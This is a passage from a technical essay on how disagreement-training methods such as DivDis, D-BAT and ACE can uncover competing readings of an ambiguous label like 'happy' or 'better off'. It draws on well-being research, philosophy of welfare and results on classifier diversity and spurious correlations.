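If each reading labels half of people "happy" ($a$ = 50%) and the correlation $r$ is 0.31, the mix rate is 34.5%. If each labels 85% "happy", it is 17.6%. The ideal mix rate for DivDis is $2a(1-a)$, and a correlation of 0.31 gives 69% of that. Both mix rates are well above the one in ten assumed for the diaries, but they probably overstate the real conflict, because one day's feelings are a rough measure of how someone usually feels. A satisfied person who had a bad Tuesday counts as a conflict case even if she is cheerful the rest of the week.

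The Gallup data also includes people somewhat like the new parent. Kahneman and Deaton report effects relative to that of a high income, so the sizes given here are rough conversions. Other things being equal, the share of people reporting stress was about seven percentage points higher among those with children at home, while their average ladder score was less than a tenth of a step lower. College graduates were about six points more likely to report stress, but their average ladder score was about 0.3 steps higher. These are group averages, so they don't prove that the same graduates were both stressed and pleased with their lives, but they suggest where to look for unlabeled conflict cases.

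Kahneman and Deaton's best-known result seemed to separate the readings more sharply. The ladder score kept rising with the logarithm of income, while the measures of feeling stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. On that result, people with high incomes would rate their lives higher if they had more money, but would feel no better.

Later work has largely contradicted this. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed Americans. At random moments, their phones asked them "How do you feel right now?", with a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life?" Both measures rose steadily with the logarithm of income, and neither levelled off. Income still tracks the two readings to different degrees, though weakly, with a correlation of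 0.09 for feelings and 0.17 for satisfaction.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found the levelling-off only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. For most others, feelings keep improving with income, and for the happiest they improve faster above $100,000.

Killingsworth and colleagues traced the original result to a problem with the label. The Gallup questions had yes-or-no answers, and at high incomes people gave the happy answer about 89% of the time. That answer could come from someone who was merely fine or from someone who was delighted. The team concluded that the questions were measuring unhappiness. Both "feels good" and "isn't unhappy" had fitted the survey answers, and researchers noticed the difference only when they had data on a finer scale.

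Whether feelings level off at all depends on how researchers fit the curve. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, reanalysed the same phone data. Bennedsen had earlier found a plateau above about $200,000, with a model that allowed a sudden jump in happiness at the threshold. When Derlin and colleagues required a continuous line, average happiness kept rising past $200,000, and the best-fitting threshold moved to $500,000, where they had few data points. At $200,000, only the 15th percentile still showed a plateau.

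Income is therefore a poor way to separate the two readings. Comparing one person's feelings with the same person's satisfaction would work better, and Killingsworth has both measures for some participants. But Derlin and colleagues note that the public version of the data contains only each person's average feeling and their income, so outsiders can't use it to find people who feel bad but are satisfied, or the reverse.

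### Observers judging what is better

A label such as "better off" compares two people or outcomes, so a conflict case is a pair that two readings rank in opposite orders. If two readings give people scores that follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that they disagree about a random pair is $\arccos(r)/\pi$, which is 40% for $r = 0.31$. Comparisons can reveal conflicts that yes-or-no labels miss, because both readings may count two people as happy but disagree about who is happier.

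Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, built one of the few large datasets of this kind, Video to Valence (V2V). It contains 26,670 short, silent internet videos, with labels for which video in a pair is more pleasant. The researchers treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing, citing the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and call pleasure "the least contentious intrinsic good". This builds the hedonist reading into the dataset. A desire theorist could accept every label and still deny that the more pleasant video shows someone better off.

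The instructions also allow several readings of "pleasant". Annotators had to pick the video they thought *other annotators* would find more pleasant. If they were uncertain, they could go by their own opinion, or imagine standing next to the person with the camera. A spectacular fall on a ski slope may be fun to watch on a phone but horrible to see in person. Annotators were not asked how well things were going for the people in the video.

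Nine annotators judged each pair that made it into the dataset, and Mazeika and colleagues kept only pairs on which eight or nine agreed. This makes for clean labels but removes conflict cases very efficiently. Suppose that 10% of the candidate pairs are conflict cases on which annotators split evenly between two readings. The chance that at least eight of nine agree on such a pair is

$$2 \times \frac{9 + 1}{2^9} = 3.9\%.$$

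If each annotator gives the usual answer 97% of the time on the other pairs, 97% of those pairs pass the filter, and conflict pairs make up only about 0.4% of the finished dataset. With an 80–20 split between the readings, 44% of conflict pairs would pass, but nearly all of them would be labeled with the majority's answer. The test set went through the same filter, so the best model's accuracy of 86.7% gives little information about pairs where the readings conflict.

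The discarded pairs would make good unlabeled data for disagreement training, because they probably contain conflict cases at a much higher rate than the pairs that were kept. They would also contain differences of taste and careless answers, and the heads could learn to disagree about those instead. This suggestion follows from the calculation, and Mazeika and colleagues did not test it.

Their other dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), keeps disagreement. For each of 61,046 videos, an average of 13 people chose which of 27 emotions it made them feel, and the label is the distribution of their answers. If half the viewers of the ski accident felt amusement and half felt pain, the label would show both. But it wouldn't show whether the amused viewers also found other accidents amusing, which would be evidence that they follow a consistent rule.

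The V2V videos all come from VCE, so Mazeika and colleagues could check how well "joy" predicts pleasantness. Joy alone picked the more pleasant video in 51% of pairs, about the same as guessing, while all 27 emotions together reached 89.6%. "Makes people feel joy" and "is pleasant" may therefore be quite different readings. However, the researchers looked for pairs with similar emotional responses, which exaggerates the difference.

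The utilitarianism part of ETHICS, an earlier dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses written scenarios instead of videos. Annotators ranked the scenarios by pleasantness, so the labels favour the hedonist reading. The final sets keep scenarios on which annotators largely agreed, a filter similar to V2V's. With text, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, a writer can greatly change how pleasant a scenario is by changing a small detail. A writer could also change a detail that affects only one reading.

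### Six cases and four readings

Suppose an engineer has short written descriptions of people, each with the label "doing well" or "not doing well". In the labelled data, people who are doing well smile, feel good, are satisfied with their lives and have things that many philosophers count as objectively good, such as friendship and achievement. The others have none of these. Four single-feature readings fit perfectly, and the following six people could serve as unlabeled cases:

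- **The new parent** is exhausted and in pain, and has the life she hoped for.
- **The deceived spouse** beams through an anniversary party and loves his marriage, unaware that his wife has been unfaithful for years and stays for his money.
- **The striving artist** works in misery and considers her life a failure, but her paintings are superb.
- **The shop assistant** smiles at customers all day in a job she hates, which leaves her no time for friends or for anything she cares about.
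- **The judo champion** has just won the title he trained for all his life. He is elated, and his face is blank.
- **The gambler** laughs and enjoys every minute at the casino while he loses his savings and his family. He hates his life and wants above all to stop gambling.

The answers in this table are judgements about invented people, not measurements. Where satisfaction and fulfilled wants give different answers, the third column shows both.

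| Case | Visible expression | Felt pleasure | Life satisfaction | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New parent | no | no | yes | yes |
| Deceived spouse | yes | yes | yes (fulfilled wants: no) | no |
| Striving artist | no | no | no (fulfilled wants: yes) | yes |
| Shop assistant | yes | no | no | no |
| Judo champion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gambler | yes | yes | no | no |

Each case separates some pairs of readings and not others:

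| Pair of readings | Cases on which they differ |
|---|---|
| Expression and pleasure | Shop assistant, champion |
| Expression and satisfaction | Parent, shop assistant, champion, gambler |
| Expression and objective goods | All six |
| Pleasure and satisfaction | Parent, gambler |
| Pleasure and objective goods | Parent, spouse, artist, gambler |
| Satisfaction and objective goods | Spouse, artist |

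If the unlabeled data contained equal numbers of all six, D-BAT could miss felt pleasure and life satisfaction, the two readings that psychologists measure most. If its first model learned to look for smiles, which are easy to spot, its second would get the lowest penalty by learning the objective-goods reading, which disagrees with the smile reading on every case. DivDis would avoid this pair, whose mutual information is 0.693 nats, but would have no preference among the other five, which each have 0.057 nats. ACE could reach zero loss with any of the six pairs if its lower bound were one sixth in each direction. These results are calculations for ideal heads. With DivDis or ACE, simplicity bias would probably decide which pair a real network learned.

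The engineer would need many varied versions of each case, because otherwise a head could learn to recognise judo. The descriptions must also state the facts that matter. The spouse's diary would not show the conflict, because the spouse doesn't know about the affair, so the description has to come from someone who does. The same problem would arise with a diary kept by someone in Nozick's experience machine. A photograph of the champion would also leave out a necessary fact, since it shows his blank face but not his elation.

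For "better off", the expression column doesn't apply, because no major theory of well-being holds that a smile in itself makes a life go well. The other three readings agree about the shop assistant and the champion, so those two cases no longer produce a conflict. The remaining four cases are harder, and philosophers dispute some of the answers in the table.

The deceived spouse resembles the businessman in Shelly Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994), who dies content without learning that his family and colleagues have deceived him. Many people feel that he was badly off. Kagan suggests that his *life* may have gone badly while *he* was well off, because facts that never changed him could not affect his own well-being. Hedonists disagree too. Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) describes a form of hedonism in which pleasure is worth more when it is taken in something true. L.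 W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) argues that satisfaction with life counts only if it is informed and autonomous, which would change the spouse's "yes" in the third column to a "no".

Whether the gambler is doing well depends on which desires count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines someone who becomes addicted to a drug and always has plenty of it. The addict wakes each morning with a strong desire for the drug and fulfils it by taking some. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, the addiction is a benefit. Parfit contrasts this view with theories that count only desires about one's life as a whole, and few people would want a life of addiction. The gambler is doing well if his desire for the next bet counts each time, but badly if his wish to stop outweighs it.

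Whether the new parent counts as better off depends on the period considered. Most hedonists care about pleasure over a whole life, so they can agree that she feels terrible this week and still think that having the child made her better off. A label that describes one day can't determine whether a classifier should predict how she feels this week or how well off she is over her whole life.

If the third column recorded fulfilled wants instead of satisfaction, it would match the objective-goods column in all six rows. The artist wants to make great paintings and has made them, though she doesn't believe it, and the spouse wants a faithful wife and doesn't have one. No head could use these cases to separate the two readings, which correspond to two of the main theories of well-being. The engineer would have to add a case like the man in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) whose only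 pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting grass is this man's good, while many objective list theorists would say that his life lacks most of what makes a life go well.

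## Do more classifiers find more readings?

The six people in the last section were enough to separate most pairs of single-feature readings, but two heads can show only two readings at a time. The obvious remedy is to train more heads, but how much that helps depends on how many readings there are, and that number grows very fast.

### Counting the readings

Suppose that a label goes with $F$ yes-or-no features, and that in the labelled data the features are either all present or all absent. The features can combine in $2^F$ ways. The labels settle two of these combinations: "happy" when every feature is present and "not happy" when none is. A rule can go either way on each of the others, so the number of readings that fit the labels is

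$$2^{\,2^F - 2}.$$

Two features leave two combinations open and give the four readings in the original diary table. Three features leave six open and give 64 readings, and four leave 14 open and give 16,384. These counts come from arithmetic rather than experiments. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models of cause and effect, where $m$ unobserved combinations leave $2^m$ models that fit the data perfectly.

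Most of the 16,384 readings are absurd. According to one of them, a person is happy with exactly one of the four features or with all four, but not with two or three. A mild restriction removes nearly all such rules: gaining a feature may never turn "happy" into "not happy". It leaves 18 readings for three features and 166 for four. With felt pleasure, life satisfaction and objective goods as the features, the 18 are:

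| Kind of reading | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 3 | Pleasure |
| Two particular features are both required | 3 | Pleasure and objective goods |
| Either of two particular features is enough | 3 | Pleasure or satisfaction |
| One is required, plus at least one of the others | 3 | Objective goods, plus pleasure or satisfaction |
| One is enough, and so are the other two together | 3 | Pleasure, or satisfaction with objective goods |
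| All three, any one, or at least two | 3 | At least two of the three |

Someone who thinks that a torturer is worse off for enjoying the work would reject this restriction, so it is not neutral. It still gives a fairer idea of how many readings a person might defend. The next table compares both counts with what 20 heads could cover if each learned a different reading.

| Features | Combinations left open | Readings that fit | Readings under the restriction | Most of the readings that fit that 20 heads could cover |
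|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 18 | 31% |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 166 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 7,579 | 0.000002% |

With four features, 20 heads could cover at most 12% of the restricted readings. Coverage weights every reading equally, so a low figure matters less if the heads include the few readings that people care about.

The unlabeled data can make the problem smaller. The six people in the last section have six of the 14 open combinations, so all 16,384 readings produce only $2^6 = 64$ patterns of answers about them. The restriction reduces these to 16. The artist has objective goods, the new parent has these and satisfaction, and the champion has both and pleasure. Along this chain, a reading's answer can change from "not happy" to "happy" at most once, which allows four patterns. The shop assistant, the gambler and the spouse form another chain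 with four patterns, giving 4 × 4 = 16 in total. Anyone who knew the features could write out all 16 by hand. But readings that share a pattern on these six people may still give different answers about a seventh.

Real labels probably involve more than two features. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that image classifiers rely on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, carry a Chinese watermark. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the tested models. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. The researchers also built a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Neither matches in only 0.25%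 of the training images, so some combinations are very rare even when the correlations are incomplete.

### Combined readings and hybrid theories

DivDis's penalty favors some of the available readings over others. In the two-feature diary calculation, the penalty was 0 when each head used a different single feature, and about 0.216 nats when one head used "feels good" and the other used "both". This preference for single features makes the heads less likely to find hybrid theories of well-being, which combine features.

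The same tilt appears with three features. Suppose that all eight combinations are equally common, that one head has learned pleasure, and that another has learned satisfaction. The table shows what different third heads would add to DivDis's loss before weighting. The balance penalty is calculated for an engineer who expects half the answers to be "happy".

| Third head answers "happy" if the person has | Mutual information with the other two heads, added up | Balance penalty |
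|---|---|---|
| Objective goods | 0 | 0 |
| An odd number of the three features | 0 | 0 |
| Objective goods, plus pleasure or satisfaction | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| At least two of the three features | 0.262 | 0 |
| All three features | 0.191 | 0.316 |

The reading in the third row resembles hybrid theories, on which goods benefit a person only if they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Its penalties are small, so the labels and simplicity bias could easily outweigh them. The odd-number rule incurs no penalty, though no one believes it. Once three heads have learned the three single features, it is the only rule left for a fourth head that fits the labels and is independent of the other three. Simplicity bias helps here, since networks are slow to learn such rules. LaBonte and Muthukumar's hard rule, which depended on whether two entries differed, was a two-feature version of the odd-number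 rule.

The three-feature experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because the heads leaned toward single features whether there were two, three or five heads.

D-BAT, which rewards outright disagreement, can have the opposite tendency. The theorem that its second model finds the other feature applies only when there are two features. With three features, suppose again that the first model has learned pleasure. To disagree with it on every conflict case, the second must answer "happy" for a person who is only satisfied, and "not happy" for a person who is satisfied and also feels good but lacks objective goods. Under that rule, gaining pleasure would make the satisfied person unhappy. If all the open combinations occur in the unlabeled data, the only two restricted readings that disagree on every conflict case are "all features required" and "any feature is enough".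 D-BAT's penalty is therefore lowest for combined readings or for odd rules like the one above, though a first model trained in the ordinary way will more often learn a single easy feature.

A good argument for single-feature heads is that they can serve as building blocks. If one head tracks pleasure and another tracks satisfaction, a person can construct "both" and "either" from their answers without further training. With $F$ accurate single-feature heads, a person can construct every reading in the count. Heads for "both" and "either" can't be combined to recover pleasure and satisfaction, because they give the same pair of answers about the new parent as about someone who enjoys a life they never wanted. Teney and colleagues suggest looking for a "basis" of elementary classifiers and then searching for the best combination. Daniels and colleagues expect a basis to help even when the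 wanted concept is a complicated function of the heads.

The reply works less well for hybrid theories than it seems to. A man might have devoted friends who bore him and a television that he loves. A pleasure head and a friendship head would both answer "yes", so the constructed reading "pleasure and friendship" would count him as well off. A hybrid theorist could object that the man's friendships do him no good because he takes no pleasure *in them*. The theory requires a relation between the two features, which two separate yes-or-no answers don't record.

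### Limits on how different the heads can be

Three yes-or-no classifiers cannot all disagree about one input, because there are only two answers, so at least two classifiers must agree. The share of pairs that can disagree falls as the set grows, from at most two out of three with three classifiers to at most 100 out of 190, or 53%, with 20.

This means that D-BAT rewards a third model most for being undecided about the cases that a person wants it to interpret. Suppose the first model gives the new parent a 5% chance of being happy and the second gives her 95%. If the third model also gives 95%, its penalty is 0.10 against the first model and 2.35 against the second, an average of 1.23. If it gives 50%, its penalty is 0.69 against each.

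DivDis trains its heads to be independent instead, which allows more heads, but still a limited number. Suppose the unlabeled data contains $m$ kinds of input and each head gives the same answer for every input of one kind. We can then write each head as a list of $m$ numbers containing its answer on each kind (1 or 0) minus its average answer. Two heads are uncorrelated when their lists are perpendicular, counting each kind in proportion to how common it is. Every list averages to zero, so all the lists lie in a space of $m - 1$ dimensions, and at most $m - 1$ heads that give both answers can be exactly uncorrelated.

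The limit is lower when the heads must also fit the labels. Every head must then answer "happy" when all features are present and "not happy" when none is, so all the lists share those two answers. If the $m$ kinds are equally common, at most $m/2$ heads can fit the labels and be uncorrelated: two heads for two features, four for three and eight for four. Any further head increases the penalty, even if it has learned a reading that people would recognise at once.

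Adding heads creates a difficulty for ACE because they can disagree in more ways. Daniels and colleagues define a conflict group as a pattern of answers in which at least two heads differ. $F$ heads have $2^F - 2$ such groups, and by default ACE splits its lower bound on the mix rate evenly among them. With four heads, a bound of 10% leaves about 0.7% for each of the 14 groups. ACE rounds down the number of inputs it selects for each group, so it would select none from a batch of 100. It needs a batch of at least 140 to select one input per group.

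The even split also assumes that every group occurs in the unlabeled data. If that data contained only the six people from the last section, four heads that had learned the four single features would leave eight groups empty. With a large enough batch, ACE would then force the heads into disagreements that these readings don't have. The version of ACE that pools all groups avoids this, but the heads could reach the required total through whichever disagreements are easiest to learn.

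Even a large and varied set of heads may not include a good one. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for suitable numbers $N$ of unlabeled inputs, there are $2N - 1$ classifiers that fit the labels, agree with one another on at most half of the inputs, and each match the intended answers on at most half. The proof borrows a set of maximally different strings from coding theory, called the Hadamard code. With four diary entries whose intended answer is "happy", seven heads could give these answers:

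| Head | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no |

Any two heads disagree on at least two entries, and each head is right about at most two entries. The theorem shows that such sets of heads exist, but not that training produces them.

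In practice, the rules that heads learn are far from arbitrary. Benoit and colleagues took the rules that heads had learned from a set of small photographs, trained fresh networks on each rule, and measured how often two networks trained on the same rule agreed about new images. Agreement was 82% for D-BAT's rules and 81% for DivDis's, close to the 83% for the human categories and well above the 63% for random answers. The heads had thus learned rules that networks learn naturally. But D-BAT's heads matched the intended categories on only 60% of test images and DivDis's on only 57%, when guessing would give 50%.

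### What happened with more heads

The most encouraging result comes from a toy problem in which Lee and colleagues trained 20 DivDis heads on points in a plane, with labelled points only in the upper left and lower right quarters. Each head had to separate the classes with a straight line. Together the heads covered the full range of lines that fit the labels, including the diagonal one that ordinary training tends to find.

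The two labelled quarters meet at the centre, so every line that separates them passes through the centre and can vary only in its angle, over a range of 90 degrees. Twenty evenly spaced lines would be less than five degrees apart, and any line that fits would agree with its nearest head on about 98% of the points. The diagonal corresponds to a reading that weighs the two features against each other, so that very pleasant feelings can make up for a life slightly off course. The boundaries of the "both" and "either" readings have a corner at the centre, so no straight line can represent them. Twenty heads covered the possible lines, but adding more would still have missed these two of the four diary readings.

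The collages of four image blocks are a harder test. The scores below are for the best classifier on each block.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% | 69.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% | 73.5% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
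| Gradient penalty, 64 networks | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

More classifiers help here, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 networks to 96 closes about half of the gap to the ceiling. Lee and colleagues conclude that giving DivDis the right number of heads is crucial, which requires knowing how many features there are. With two heads, three blocks scored well above chance, which suggests that one head was using more than one block. Teney and colleagues warn that too few models may mix several features together, while too many may each learn only part of the intended rule.

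These scores cover four of the 16,384 possible readings, and nobody tested for combinations of those four. A head that perfectly learned "digit and house number both required" would score 75% on each of those two blocks, so it would look like a mediocre detector of either.

Adding models also didn't help when a method failed for other reasons. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with collages twice as wide and tall, 16 networks with the gradient penalty found only the digit, while four DivDis heads still averaged about 73%.

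Benoit and colleagues give the most discouraging evidence. They used the completely correlated version of the birds on land or water, and Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. For Office-Home, they trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. For each method, they took the network design that had come second with two classifiers and checked whether adding more classifiers could close the gap to the best design. Scores are for the best classifier in each set, measured on the worst group for the birds and on average for the objects.

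| Test and method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best design, 2 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Birds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Objects, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Objects, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Adding classifiers raised scores by at most 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, while using a better network raised them by 10 to 21. On the bird dataset, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, so the second remained the best. Pretraining made an even larger difference. With two heads and the same architecture, DivDis scored 25.0% on the bird dataset when starting from random weights and 70.5% when starting from a network trained on ImageNet.

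The best head's accuracy on the birds fell as Benoit and colleagues raised the number of DivDis heads toward 64. They tentatively suggest that this happens because DivDis averages its penalty over all pairs of heads, and training no longer reduces that average well when there are more than about eight heads. This is plausible, because 64 heads form 2,016 pairs. If two heads were identical and all the others independent, the average penalty would be only 0.693/2,016, or about 0.0003, so training would do almost nothing to separate the two. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

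These results are consistent with those from the 20 heads in the plane. In that experiment, the rules varied only in angle, every head had the right form, and unlabeled points filled the plane, so each change of angle changed some answers. Success meant spanning the set of rules. In the bird photographs, the researchers had planted one rival to the intended reading, and success meant finding a head that recognised birds accurately. A third head that learned "waterbird on water" would have added a reading without improving the score. The bird experiment therefore shows that more heads don't make up for a poor network, but it can't show how many readings the heads found. The number of readings matters more for someone studying "happy", and no experiment with realistic data has measured it.

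### Estimating how many readings are missing

If a search turns up five readings, are there five or five hundred? For simple kinds of model, a program can find out by listing every model that fits. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, define it as all models in a class $H$ whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

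$$R(H, \epsilon) = \{\, h \in H : E[L(h, Z)] \le E[L(h_{\text{ref}}, Z)] + \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $L$ is the error of a model on data $Z$, and $E$ is the average over the population. The set is close to Lee and colleagues' near-optimal set, which they describe as an extension of the idea. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the whole class that belong to the set.

For rules built from $F$ yes-or-no features, the ratio can be calculated exactly. There are $2^{2^F}$ possible rules, and the labels fix the output for two combinations of features, so a quarter of the rules fit. Someone who didn't know this could estimate the ratio by sampling, which Zuin and Veloso recommend when checking every model would take too long. About 250 of 1,000 random rules on four features would fit. A quarter of all 65,536 rules is 16,384 rules that fit, and subtracting the readings already found gives the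 number missing.

This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, so the ratio compares volumes instead of counting readings, and many settings of the weights give identical answers. Random weights also almost never fit the labels. Zuin and Veloso therefore train models on random subsets of the features. They group the models that perform well by which features drive their answers, then pick contrasting members. On a table of facts about people, some models would be trained without the column for feelings, but a diary has no such column to remove.

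Ambiguity and discrepancy, two measures of predictive multiplicity, show how many cases are in dispute, not how many readings there are. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose answer changes under at least one model that fits nearly as well as the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share that changes when a single such model replaces the chosen one. In the diaries with a 10% mix rate, both measures are 10% for someone who starts with "feels good". The life-as-wanted reading alone produces these figures, and adding the "both" and "either" readings doesn't change them. Two heads can be enough to find the disputed cases, because "all features required" and "any feature is enough" disagree about every conflict case, however many features there are. A person who only wants to know when to distrust a classifier may need just those two.

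Khanzadeh and colleagues use a proof instead of a count. Their method keeps every model that fits the evidence, runs tests on which some of them disagree, and discards those that give the wrong answer. It stops when no allowed test can separate the remaining models. The set of models doubles with each unobserved combination, so the program uses integer programming to check whether two remaining models could still disagree, without listing them all. They argue that checking only a sample of the models can't certify the result. Twenty heads that agree about the new parent are only a sample, and a twenty-first reading may disagree.

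The proof also depends on a complete list of candidates. In experiments on networks that read coloured digits, every certificate held when the true description of the network was among the candidates. When a network bypassed a component that all the candidates relied on, some certificates were invalid and nothing indicated it. Twenty random tests exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. A search for readings of "better off" could take the same precaution by testing the surviving candidates on randomly chosen cases as well as on cases where the known readings disagree.

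Ecologists have another approach to incomplete lists. They estimate how many species a survey has missed from how often it recorded the rare ones. Suppose that an engineer runs disagreement training 100 times and records one newly learned reading from each run. The runs yield 12 readings, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will find something new is the number of readings seen once divided by the number of runs, here 4%. Chao's estimate of the number still unseen is

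$$\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = \frac{4^2}{2 \times 2} = 4,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of readings seen once and twice. It is a lower bound, so the engineer should expect at least 16 readings.

These figures are invented, and the method could fail badly on real data. In Teney and colleagues' collage experiment, all 160 ordinary networks (32 in each of five runs) relied on the digit, although three other blocks predicted the label just as well. No reading appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new one would be zero. The estimators depend on repeated runs having a reasonable chance of finding every reading that exists, and simplicity bias can reduce that chance to almost nothing.

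The assumption of independent draws also fails if the engineer counts heads instead of runs, because training deliberately makes the heads in one run differ. The engineer must also decide when two heads have the same reading. If they must give identical answers on every diary, small errors will make nearly every head count as a new reading, and the estimate will become very large. If 95% agreement is enough, readings that differ only about new parents will be counted as one.

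Varying the network design would widen the sample of readings. Benoit and colleagues built a set of images on which a plain network and a convolutional one, a type designed for images, preferred different rules. With one collection of unlabeled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using the plain network and 56.7% using the convolutional one. With another collection, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. An engineer who pooled runs from several designs could find readings that restarting a single design would never produce. The estimate of missing readings would then cover every reading that at least one of the designs could readily learn.

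## Which readings stay hidden however many classifiers are trained?

An engineer could train hundreds of heads on many network designs and still miss readings, for three reasons. The input may lack the evidence needed to tell the readings apart. For example, a photograph of a smiling woman doesn't show whether her life is going as she wants. The unlabeled data may contain no cases where the readings conflict, as when every new diary comes from someone both cheerful and satisfied. Or the heads may disagree about something irrelevant, such as the length of a diary entry.

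### Evidence the input lacks

A classifier computes its answer from the input, so the answer can't carry more information about a person's life than the input does. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are smiling, and 70% of the smiling people are satisfied with their lives, compared with 30% of the others. If nothing else in the photographs helps predict satisfaction, the most accurate satisfaction classifier answers "yes" for every smiling face and "no" for every other face. It is correct for 70% of the people, and it gives the same answers as a smile detector.

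The two readings conflict for 30% of these people, but the photographs don't show which 30%. Disagreement training makes this worse because DivDis and D-BAT penalise identical heads, which would push the second head away from the best available satisfaction rule and toward another feature that varies, such as the lighting. More heads would add more rules about lighting and clothes.

Two people can look alike in their photographs when only one is satisfied, and no function of the photograph can label both correctly. Daniels and colleagues rule out such cases by defining a concept as a function from inputs to labels. Real photographs do contain weak clues, such as a wedding ring or a hospital bed. A head that used them might beat 70%, but it would learn which kinds of people tend to be satisfied, and it would mislabel a contented patient. The remedy is a better input, such as the person's own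 account of her life.

### Data in which the readings never come apart

Now suppose the diaries do contain the evidence, but feelings and satisfaction match in every entry, labelled or not. The two readings then give identical answers, so no disagreement loss can separate them.

A larger sample can include conflict cases that are rare, but not ones that the source never produces. If one diary in 10,000 is a conflict case, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time, but a sample of 30,000 will contain at least one about 95% of the time.

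Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a similar limit for a related technique called invariant learning. It uses labelled data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, and looks for features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. In the part of their model that matters here,

$$Y = \langle w, X_{\text{stable}} \rangle + \varepsilon, \qquad X_{\text{other}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \eta^{(e)}.$$

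To apply this to welfare, let $Y$ be a score for how well a person's life is going, $X_{\text{stable}}$ the person's satisfaction, and $X_{\text{other}}$ how much the person smiles. Here $w$ is a vector of fixed weights, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are random noise, and $\mu^{(e)}$ is how much smiling rises with the score in country $e$.

If $\mu$ is the same in every country, the countries are statistically identical. Smiling then predicts the score equally well everywhere, just as satisfaction does, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no amount of data can identify the stable feature. But if people in one country smile less at the same level of well-being, a rule based on smiles makes different errors there, which reveals that smiling is not the stable feature.

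The amount of variation also determines how much data the method needs. Under further assumptions, the number of examples required from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ the number of stable ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how much the behaviour of the unstable features differs between environments. Halving it quadruples the data needed, and at zero the requirement is infinite. In tests on artificial data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features that the method found from 20% to 100%. With 4 stable features among 20, as in their standard setting, picking at random would also find 20%.

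Variation between countries helps only if it involves the shortcut in question. If countries differ only in how much people smile, comparing them can expose smiling as a shortcut, but not a habit of mentioning other people in diaries. One general guarantee of success requires at least one more environment than there are unstable dimensions, so three shortcuts would require four countries. Fewer can be enough when the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

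Even when the data vary enough to identify the stable feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a reasonable amount of data, but any fast algorithm would have to solve a problem they assume is hard. In their artificial tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. But exhaustive search must check 4,845 sets to choose 4 features out of 20, and about 3.9 million to choose 4 out of 100.

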